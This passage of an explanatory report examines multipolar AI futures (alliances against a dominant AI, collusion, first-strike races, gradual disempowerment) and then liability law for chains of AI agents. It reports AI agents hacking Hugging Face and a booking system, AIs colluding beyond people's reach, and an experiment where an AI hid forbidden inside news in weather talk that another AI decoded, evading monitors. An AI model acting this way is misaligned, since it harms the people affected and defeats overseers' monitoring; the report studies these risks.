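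Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to include some systems of many agents. A democratic world republic would count, and so would a moral code that agents enforced on one another, if it was strict enough to coordinate the whole world. A group of AIs that could reliably stop any would-be ruler would therefore come close to being a singleton itself. People living under such a system would care less about the number of AIs than about whether people could still change the rules.

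### An alliance against the strongest

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes an alliance of AIs and people against any AI that tries to exploit the others. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a power that people accept in return for protection and order.

The model comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. In human groups, some people want to rule, but the others often join forces to stop them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons make it easier to stop a would-be ruler, because a small person with a pistol can defeat a much stronger one.

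Hendrycks thinks that rules and incentives may prevent a malicious AI from emerging, but that an alliance is the best defence against one that already exists. He wants developers to build in, from the outset, the means for AIs with different goals to cooperate openly. By contrast, the internet's designers left security until later, and engineers have spent decades patching the result.

He expects the alliance to be necessary because competition favours selfish AIs. Companies will copy whichever agents succeed, including those that break rules without getting caught. *The Selfish Machine* disputes this because people select the AIs and can look ahead. They may prefer docile ones, much as farmers bred tamer animals. But the paper accepts that AIs which reproduced and competed without human supervision could be a grave danger.

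As an example of when an alliance can work, suppose one agent has 40 units of power, four others have 15 each, and the side with more power wins.

| What the four weaker agents do | Power against the leader | Power on the leader's side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four resist | 60 | 40 | They restrain the leader |
| Three resist, one stands aside | 45 | 40 | They restrain it narrowly |
| Two resist, two stand aside | 30 | 40 | The leader prevails |
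| Three resist, one joins the leader | 45 | 55 | The leader prevails |

The leader has to win over only one of the four, for instance by promising it a share of the gains. It may not need to win over any. Since three are enough, each agent can hope to be the one that stays out of the fight and avoids losses. If each joins independently with a probability of 80%, at least three join 82% of the time. If the probability is 60%, at least three join only 48% of the time.

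Waiting also helps the leader. Suppose it grows by 10% a round and the others by 5%, as A and B did in the earlier example. After three rounds, three agents are no longer enough, and after nine, the leader is stronger than all four together. The alliance therefore has to act while the leader still looks manageable, which is when the members are least likely to agree that action is needed.

Adding up power in this way is a simplification. Four agents without a common plan may be weaker than the sum of their individual power, while defenders who only have to hold out may need less power than an attacker. But the basic condition comes from Hendrycks, who says the alliance is useless once one agent is stronger than the rest combined. He considers this a real possibility because power is often very unevenly distributed. As an example, he says eight billionaires own as much as the poorest half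 of the world's population.

Hendrycks gives two further ways the alliance could fail. AIs may have so few weaknesses that the weaker ones have no equivalent of the pistol, which lets a weak person defeat a strong one. Teaching AIs to cooperate would also be catastrophic if those in the alliance turned on people. He still thinks a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less dangerous than a single powerful one.

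People would have to remain useful to the AIs to keep them loyal, and Hendrycks doubts that people have much to offer. Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. Corals, for example, shelter algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material the algae produce. Developers could try to build AIs that work properly only if people are doing well, but Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs that escape this dependence.

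Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. She applies Aristotle's classification of governments by how many rule and for whose benefit. A singleton would be a good king or a tyrant, and a few competing superintelligences would probably form an oligarchy that served itself. Inoue prefers an "ecosystem" in which many AIs, people and companies depend on one another, because every member would lose if the system collapsed. The classification is useful, but her case for an ecosystem assumes the mutual dependence that Hendrycks expects to disappear.

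### The odds of having an AI on people's side

Most of these schemes become more promising if at least some of the AIs are aligned, meaning that they share people's values. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. People would then have a 10% chance of a good ruler if there were only one superintelligence, but if there were very many, about a tenth of them would almost certainly be on people's side. The philosophers think having many is probably safer, because a large enough aligned minority could protect people. Even if most of the AIs were misaligned, people could have some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

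If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But one aligned AI in ten may be too few, and AIs with the same training are likely to be all aligned or all misaligned. The table shows how much both points matter. In the middle column, four of the ten AIs run on one model and three on each of two others, and AIs on the same model are assumed to be either all aligned or all misaligned.

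| Aligned AIs needed to protect people | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs on three models | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 27% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 2.8% | 10% |

If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned and people need only one aligned AI as an ally, ten independent AIs are much safer than a single superintelligence. If people need three allies, the single superintelligence is safer. Shared training makes it less likely that people have any ally, since ten copies of one model give them only one chance, but it also makes it more likely that most of the AIs are allies. Diversity therefore helps most if a small minority of aligned AIs can protect people, and it hurts if a majority is needed.

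Real AIs would probably fall between these columns, because different models already tend to make the same mistakes. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor discusses whether random errors in AIs' values might cancel out if developers built a vast number of AIs that negotiated with one another. This would require the errors to be unrelated and the AIs to have equal bargaining power, and the blogger considers both assumptions optimistic.

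One aligned AI may also be too weak to help on its own. If it has 15 of the 100 units of power in the earlier example, it needs two of the other weak agents to help it stop the leader. These allies don't have to share its values, because they may have selfish reasons to fear a ruler. But once the leader has been stopped, they have no particular reason to go on protecting people.

The same arithmetic is an argument against having several AIs once alignment works well. If each of ten independent AIs has a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten are aligned is only about 35%. If a single misaligned AI could do irreparable harm, for instance by releasing a deadly virus, people would be safer with one AI that has a 90% chance of being aligned. Several AIs are the better choice only if the aligned ones can stop such an attack.

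Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that superintelligences might fight one another for a long time, with people as the casualties. Even a small yearly risk adds up, since a 2% chance of a ruinous war each year means a 64% chance of at least one in 50 years. The philosophers leave open how likely such conflict is and call their preference for several superintelligences tentative.

### Whether rivals have time to defend themselves

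Several AIs can't restrain one another if the first one disables the rest before they are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. The first AI starts to prepare an attack as soon as it is powerful enough. A second AI reaches the same stage after a lag and starts to prepare a defence. Only one AI survives if preparing the attack takes less time than the lag plus the time needed to prepare the defence.

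In one example, taking the unit as a day, the attack takes about 30 days. The second AI lags the first by about 15 days and needs about 3 more to prepare its defence, so it is ready on about day 18, well before the attack. Allowing for some uncertainty in each figure, the chance that only one AI survives is about 0.3%. In another example, the lag is about 60 days and the attack takes only 6, so the first AI almost certainly wins. The time an AI takes to become powerful does not affect the comparison if it is the same for both.

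The philosophers provisionally think it fairly likely that attacks will be quicker to prepare than defences, and that the lag will be longer than the attack takes. Both would leave only one AI. They base the first judgment partly on research into computer security. If attacker and defender each have time to find only one flaw in a system, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will probably succeed. If both put in much more effort, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws.

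Their model suggests that people who want several AIs should invest heavily in defence and keep the leading developers close together. But closer competition gives each developer a stronger reason to skip safety tests, which is the kind of race that Bostrom wanted a singleton to end. The model also assumes that the first AI wants to attack, which a cautious or well-aligned AI might not.

### AIs that reach a deal without people

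Rivalry among AIs protects people only until the AIs find that they can gain more by cooperating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that equally powerful AIs with different goals could cooperate so closely that they acted as one. Bayesian Investor describes how they might do this by reading one another's code, estimating what each could gain through conflict, and adopting a shared goal that gives each at least that much.

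*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (MIRI, 2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the objection. It argues that people respect one another's property but still take eggs from hens, and that an AI that took people's property would likewise not look like a thief to other AIs. Two AIs might trust each other because they could inspect each other's minds, or because they had jointly supervised the building of a successor to represent them both. People couldn't safely join such a deal because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

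MIRI compares human ownership in a world of superintelligences to mice legally owning a city. The mice would make decisions by running across a board, and the city's human residents would have to obey them. MIRI expects those residents to end up with the real power, though nobody can predict when or how.

Suppose two equally strong AIs compete for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 30 of those units. Each AI can expect 35 units from fighting and 50 from an equal split. They could leave people 20 units, take 40 each and still do better than in a war, but they don't have to. If people could shut down power stations worth 20 units to the AIs, they could demand up to 20 units for keeping the stations running. People's share therefore depends on what they can withhold, unless the AIs care about people.

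Bayesian Investor argues that such deals may be harder than they sound, because an AI's values may not exist as a formula that another AI could read, and an AI could show one program while running another. The blogger doubts that AIs at roughly human level would cooperate this closely, so people might have some time to prepare. In response to the first problem, MIRI says AIs could redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to verify.

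Another answer is to design the AIs so that they find it hard to collude. Bayesian Investor summarises a set of measures by the engineer Eric Drexler:

- several different systems compete to propose solutions;
- other systems look for errors, and any one of them can expose a deceptive plan;
- each system starts every task without memories of earlier ones;
- each system gets only the information it needs for its task.

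Different critics are valuable because conspirators have to win over all of them. If five critics each have an independent 60% chance of exposing a harmful plan, at least one does so 99% of the time. If all five react identically because they share a model, the chance stays at 60%. The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks developers could bear the burden of Drexler's measures, but expects that they won't take it on unless they worry about collusion. Bayesian Investor sees a 50% chance that these measures would provide enough time to find a more stable solution.

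Drexler's measures conflict with Brin's plan. Brin wants AIs to have lasting identities, so that others can hold them to account and reward them. But an AI that remembers its dealings can also return a favour to a rival that once kept quiet about its misconduct. It may be best to give trading agents lasting identities and have systems without memory inspect them.

The evidence from existing agents is mixed. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had bad inside news about Microsoft and had been told not to disclose it, but was allowed to talk about the weather. When someone asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human observers found the hint obscure, but a second AI worked out that the news was bad and changed its investment advice. An inspector and the agent it inspects could communicate in the same way.

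The attack on Hugging Face suggests that AIs may fail to keep one another in check outside the laboratory. Few of the agents on the message board stayed out of the attack, and AI reviewers later tended to see it from the attackers' point of view. However, nearly all the attackers ran on one model and had the same goal, so the attack is weaker evidence about AIs from rival companies. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, by contrast, copies of one model haggled hard because they served different people.

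In the simulated market with two firms, a separate system with fixed rules imposed the sanctions that reduced collusion, so the firms' agents couldn't offer it a share of the profits. This suggests combining rival AIs with a simple referee that has nothing to gain from a deal. But a simple referee can only enforce rules defined in advance, and agents may find ways around them.

### Losing influence without a takeover

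Even if AIs kept one another perfectly in check, people could gradually lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, while governments need taxpayers and rely on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI is trying to seize power.

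In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI replaces most workers, people will lose wages and therefore influence as customers. Governments could resemble some oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

People could become richer while this happened. Suppose people decide how to spend 90 units a year and AIs decide how to spend 10, and people's spending grows by 3% a year while the AIs' grows by 30%.

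| Year | People's spending | AIs' spending | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 121 | 138 | 47% |
| 20 | 163 | 1,900 | 8% |

After 20 years, people spend 81% more than at the start but control only 8% of the total. If a thousand equal AIs share the rest, each controls less than 0.1%. No AI dominates the others, and the HHI is close to zero. The growth rates are invented, but the example shows how measures of concentration among AIs could miss the fall in people's share.

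Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and they think it could become absolute. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could no longer afford basic necessities. Competition between AIs wouldn't prevent this and could make it worse. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions might lose business to a rival that let AIs make them.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that government, culture and the economy would correct one another. One system can distort the others instead, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape laws and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on wages, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Finally, companies, governments and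 individuals all have their own reasons to adopt AI, so all three systems may drift away from people's interests at once.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody knows how quickly or how far the process would go. People might keep their influence through votes, share ownership or laws that reserve some decisions for them. Pensioners vote and own property long after they stop working, which shows that people can keep power without being economically useful. But they live in states that still depend on other people's work, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

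Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They recommend measuring it first, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AIs make, and how much money AIs spend without supervision. To protect people's influence, a limit would have to apply to all AIs combined, because a thousand agents could each stay below an individual limit while people's share fell to 8%.

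## What current law covers and who is liable

A limit on what all AIs together may spend would need legislation. So far, legislators and courts are mostly working on the more basic question of who pays when an agent causes harm.

An AI agent is not liable for what it does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't disclaim responsibility for its AI agent as it might for an employee who was on a personal errand. Baker McKenzie (2026) likewise finds that accountability generally falls on the people and companies behind the agent.

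Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an agent can bind its principal to a contract that no person has reviewed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for the wrong answer it gave.

These rules are fairly clear when one company's agent deals with one customer. They become much less clear when agents hire other companies' agents.

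### A spoiled batch of vaccines

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a chain in which an agent from company X hands part of its task to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z. The combination, which no person chose, causes harm.

Suppose a warehouse stores $90,000 worth of vaccines for a clinic and uses company X's agent to run the building. X's agent hires company Y's agent to control the cooling. Y's agent asks company Z's agent for the highest safe temperature, and Z's agent answers "46", meaning 46°F (about 8°C), which is correct. Y's agent reads the number as Celsius and concludes that the room needs no cooling, so the vaccines spoil. Z sells mainly to Americans and Y mainly to Europeans, and each company has tested its agent only with its own customers.

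The clinic could start with product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The component parts doctrine generally protects a supplier whose part was sound, unless the supplier was heavily involved in fitting it into the finished product. Y and Z would both say that their agents were sound, so the clinic would turn to X as the company that assembled the parts. But as Srinivasan points out, the doctrine assumes that someone chose fixed parts in advance. X never specified any, because its agent picked Y's agent while running, and Y's agent picked Z's.

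A court might still treat X as the assembler, because X built an agent that hires strangers and could have limited it to partners X had tested. The court would also have to accept that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but that was an early ruling and other courts may disagree.

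The second possibility is an employer's liability for its employees, called respondeat superior. Srinivasan argues that it fails because nobody can identify a principal who authorised the particular act. But employers can be liable for acts they never authorised if those acts fall within the job. The bigger obstacle is that Y resembles an independent contractor and isn't X's employee, and whoever hires a contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's mistakes. Treating agents as tools doesn't help the clinic either, because each company would answer for its own tool, and all three tools worked as designed.

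That leaves joint liability, which applies when several parties' wrongful acts contribute to the same harm. In California, the clinic could then collect its whole financial loss from any one of the companies, but it would first have to show what each did wrong. Z's agent may have left out the unit, or Y's agent may have received it and dropped it. According to Srinivasan, companies often keep no log of such exchanges, so the clinic couldn't prove which happened and a court would have no basis for dividing the blame.

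Courts have occasionally helped victims in this position. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who lost the use of an eye but couldn't show whose shot had hit it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. That rule relied on both hunters having been careless, so it won't help the clinic if only one of the three companies was careless, or none was.

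The clinic would probably sue the warehouse, which had agreed to keep the vaccines cold. The warehouse would then try to recover the money from X. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has changed its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If X had such terms and they held up in court, the warehouse would bear the loss, even though it had never heard of Y or Z. X's agent might also have agreed to waive Y's liability when it hired Y's agent, in a contract that no person read.

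### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

This stops defendants such as X from arguing that their agent acted on its own, but the clinic still has to prove its case under the ordinary rules. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame. For example, X can argue that Y's agent misread a number.

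Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence, but the wording seems broad enough to take it away from all of them. Her objection is stronger on dividing the loss, because the statute has no rule for that.

X could also have a good argument that it couldn't have foreseen the problem. Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in particular pairs, and X can't test its agent with every agent on the market. The clinic could reply that X didn't have to predict a problem with this particular pair, only to know that agents that have never worked together sometimes misunderstand each other. Courts often accept a general risk of this kind as foreseeable, so X shouldn't rely on winning on this point.

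### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

Criminal law has a different gap when an agent breaks into a computer. Under the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime (Alston & Bird, 2026). But prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

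Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced by "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to the CFAA as it stands. The two views are compatible because the conduct matches the crime but the required state of mind is missing.

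The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argued that companies can't plead ignorance after several such incidents. This seems to be a stronger argument that they were careless than that they committed a crime, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer now.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only if they lost at least $5,000. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If this had happened in the United States, the removed person's loss would have been far below the minimum.

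Two lawsuits against OpenAI avoid some of these problems by relying on other laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. One company ran all the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so these cases are unlikely to settle how X, Y and Z would share liability.

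### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap over intent. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes three main changes:

- An operator would be liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
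- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could go to court to stop operators and developers that commit or attempt hacking offences.

Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen "if it passes", so the bill has no legal force yet.

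The change for developers is more important. Prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone wanted the break-in, only that the company should have known about the danger and did too little. The change for operators is harder to interpret because recklessness normally means that a person consciously ignores a serious risk, and it isn't obvious how a court would apply that to software. Hawley's own preview, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, made more sense here because it applied the recklessness test to the people who designed or deployed the agent.

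The bill would only partly help with chains of agents. Suppose Z's agent breaks into a drug company's database to look up the safe temperature. Z could be liable as the developer. X knowingly ran its own agent but didn't know that Z's agent was involved, and X could argue that it never operated Z's agent. In the original example, the bill wouldn't help the clinic, because nobody hacked anything.

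Some other bills in Congress come closer to the clinic's problem. One is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which is aimed at consumers' agents. His draft would forbid an agent's provider from transferring the agent's authority to another entity without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization" (DLA Piper, 2026). If a similar rule covered businesses, X's agent would have had to ask the warehouse before giving Y's agent control of the cooling. That would restore a human decision at every handoff, although people who get too many such requests tend to approve them without reading them. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

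The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a business using the AI could ask a court to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The warehouse might therefore be dropped, but the clinic would still have to work out which of the three developers to blame. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The clinic is a third party because it has no contract with X, Y or Z.

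### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For high-risk uses, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure, the provider has to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

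The Act generally requires a provider that builds another company's component into a high-risk system to have a written agreement about the information and technical access the supplier will provide. This requirement works for components that engineers choose months before release, but not for an agent that finds a partner in half a second. Srinivasan argues that liability is then split among model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers, none of which can see the whole chain. A deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf.

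Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider normally has up to 15 days after it learns of the incident, but only two if critical infrastructure is involved.

The European Commission drafted guidelines on how to apply this article, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised them for assuming that each incident comes from a single failure of a single system. Their example is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to a state, split the operation into tasks that looked harmless and had Claude carry them out one by one. Under the draft, no single task would clearly have been a reportable incident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines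 to cover harm that builds up over many events or arises between systems, including harm to shared interests such as public health and democratic institutions.

The Act is broader than the draft guidelines because its definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to. If Z's agent were a high-risk system, its answer could therefore count as a serious incident. But Z can report only what it knows about, and it may never learn that the vaccines spoiled. Requiring whoever discovers the damage to notify every company in the chain would help, if there were a record of which companies were involved.

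In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become binding that August. However, the duty comes from the Act, and the guidelines only explain it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should have little practical effect before those dates.

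Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with compensation. It explicitly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. This addresses much of the problem of missing logs. But the directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes property used only for business. A patient who fell ill because of a spoiled dose could claim under it, while the clinic couldn't recover the $90,000.

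### What regulators have published

Regulators have so far published mainly voluntary guidance on agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, was the first government framework specifically for agentic systems, according to Srinivasan. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions from the start and to decide which people are accountable for it.

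In the United States, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity and authentication as a core research priority. A House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give NIST a year to write standards that let an organisation "allow, deny, or revoke" an agent's access and interactions at any time, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer. The standards would remain voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

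The UK's competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which published a paper on agentic AI on 31 March 2026. The forum can't make rules, so the paper contributes to discussion, and each regulator continues to apply its existing law. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they focus on the company that offers a service to the public and the content it produces, rather than on how liability is divided when several companies' agents are involved.

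| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Use to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Binding law | No company can blame the AI's autonomy |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Binding law | None unless someone intended a break-in |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | Some records and reports, but no compensation |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding law | Little, because they focus on public services |
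| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Evidence of what a careful company would do |
| NIST's initiative | Voluntary standards work | Possibly better records later |
| UK forum's paper | Discussion | None directly |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | None, because nobody hacked anything |

Guidance can still influence a court case. To prove negligence, the clinic has to show that a company failed to take reasonable precautions, and a judge may look at published standards to decide what was reasonable. If NIST recommended that agents state their units and Y's agent didn't check them, Y would have a weaker defense even though the standard was voluntary.

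### Logs, and rules for dividing the loss

Srinivasan proposes three remedies. Regulators would require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it. Each agent would need a verifiable identity linked to its developer. Legislators would have to decide how developers share liability when their agents combine without human approval.

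The first two are largely practical problems. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, has already published a common format for recording agents' actions and tool calls. The main thing missing is a legal duty to use such formats. With a log, the clinic could check in minutes whether the number 46 came with a unit.

The third remedy involves a choice between rules, and Srinivasan mentions three possible ones. Suppose a court would assign 50% of the blame for the clinic's $90,000 loss to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, and Z has gone bankrupt. The table shows how each rule might apply in this case.

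| Rule | What the clinic recovers with a log | Without a log |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for its own share of the fault | $72,000 | Perhaps nothing |
| Any company at fault can have to pay the full amount | $90,000 | Perhaps nothing |
| X is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise | Up to $90,000, depending on what X can prove | $90,000 |

Making X responsible by default seems the best of these options when a chain's records are poor. X built the agent that started the chain, and it would gain a strong reason to hire only agents that keep logs and are backed by well-funded companies. The rule is meant to protect outsiders, but it could also make the market more concentrated. X may decide to work only with the largest providers or its own agents, and small developers might find it too risky to run a coordinating agent at all.

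Legislators also have to choose between strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agents cause even if it was careful, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The two rules often lead to the same precautions, but only strict liability makes the company pay for harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Suppose each handoff to an unfamiliar agent earns X $1 but causes outsiders an average of $2 in such harm. X would continue the handoffs under negligence, because it wouldn't pay for the harm, but would stop under strict liability, because it would lose an average of $1 on each one.

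The same reasoning could stop useful activity, because X would pay for all the harm but keep only part of the benefit. If the handoff also saved the customer $5, society would be better off if X continued, though X could then charge the customer more. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a narrower version, with strict liability for developers and some deployers when AI contributes to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It worries that courts may otherwise treat a criminal's misuse of a model as an intervening cause that frees the developer from liability, leaving victims to sue a criminal with little money. In a chain of agents, X might similarly argue that an unexpected act by Z's agent broke the link between X's conduct and the harm.

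### Agents, or groups of them, as legal entities

*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, defends a more radical proposal to make agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties of their own but not necessarily any rights. An agent could then literally break competition law. The alternative is to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have broken the law.

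Such duties would give developers a clearer target when they train agents to obey the law. But they wouldn't get the clinic compensated, because an agent with no money can't pay damages.

*How to Count AIs*, the paper cited earlier on agents' need for computing power, proposes solving this with a new kind of company that people would own and AIs would run. The company could hold property, make contracts and be sued. If the three agents in the example worked through one such company, the clinic could sue it without proving which agent made the mistake.

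But someone would have to set up the company beforehand, and the agents in the example worked together for a few seconds and will probably never do so again. The owners could also leave the company with almost no assets, leaving nothing for a victim to collect, as people sometimes do with ordinary shell companies. Legislators would therefore need to require minimum capital or insurance.

Partnership law can treat a group as one without registration. Courts can find that people who run a business together for profit are partners even if they never signed anything, and each partner is then liable for what the others do in the course of the business. This could work for a stable group of agents that shares its profits, but normally not for X, Y and Z, because Y's agent did a single job for a fee.

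Treating a group as one entity may also conflict with preventing dominance. A company run by AIs could own property, with legal protection, and continue for decades. This would be very useful to a group of agents trying to entrench itself. If legislators create such companies, they should make sure people can always dissolve them.

### Why insurance is difficult

Compulsory insurance would let the clinic recover its money even if the company at fault had gone bankrupt. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that a panel in Washington on 13 October discussed a version based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each nuclear plant has private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the plants' operators contribute to a common pool, and the law caps their total liability.

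Insurers could also help prevent harm, for instance by charging less for agents that keep logs and check units. But Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were moving to exclude some AI risks from their policies.

One reason for their reluctance is that many agents run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of their agents. Their combined losses average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in less than one year in 500, so an insurer can plan for it. If all the agents share a model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but most insurers couldn't survive a $1 billion loss.

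A common pool would have the same problem if everyone who paid into it used the same model. The government would probably have to cover the largest losses, and it could charge companies more for using a model that many others also use. A cap on liability would make insurance easier to obtain but would weaken companies' reasons to prevent the worst accidents, because someone else would pay for any losses above the cap.

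### Rules for the whole system

Liability and insurance usually take effect after someone is harmed. Some proposals instead regulate the environment in which agents meet. Fernández Ashman and colleagues refer to legal experts in the EU who want explicit technical means of intervening in a whole system, such as kill switches or circuit breakers. Legislators could also make marketplace operators responsible for admitting only insured agents that keep logs and state their units.

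The marketplace operator is a sensible choice because it can see both sides of a handoff. If X's agent had found Y's through a marketplace, and Y's had found Z's there too, the operator could have noticed that one agent worked in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. It could also suspend an agent while someone investigated. But agents that contact each other directly have no operator, and strict duties on marketplaces might encourage more agents to deal directly. A law of this kind would work best if insurers or courts also treated direct dealings as riskier.

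### No limit on an AI's power as such

The binding laws described here regulate people and companies, and they mostly treat an AI system as a product or a tool. None of them limits how much money, computing power or influence an AI system may have. Competition law can restrain a company that abuses a dominant position, including through its AI agents, but it doesn't apply to an agent separately from the company.

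The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider then has extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing serious risks. But the provider can still build a larger model, and the Act doesn't limit what agents running on it may own or control.

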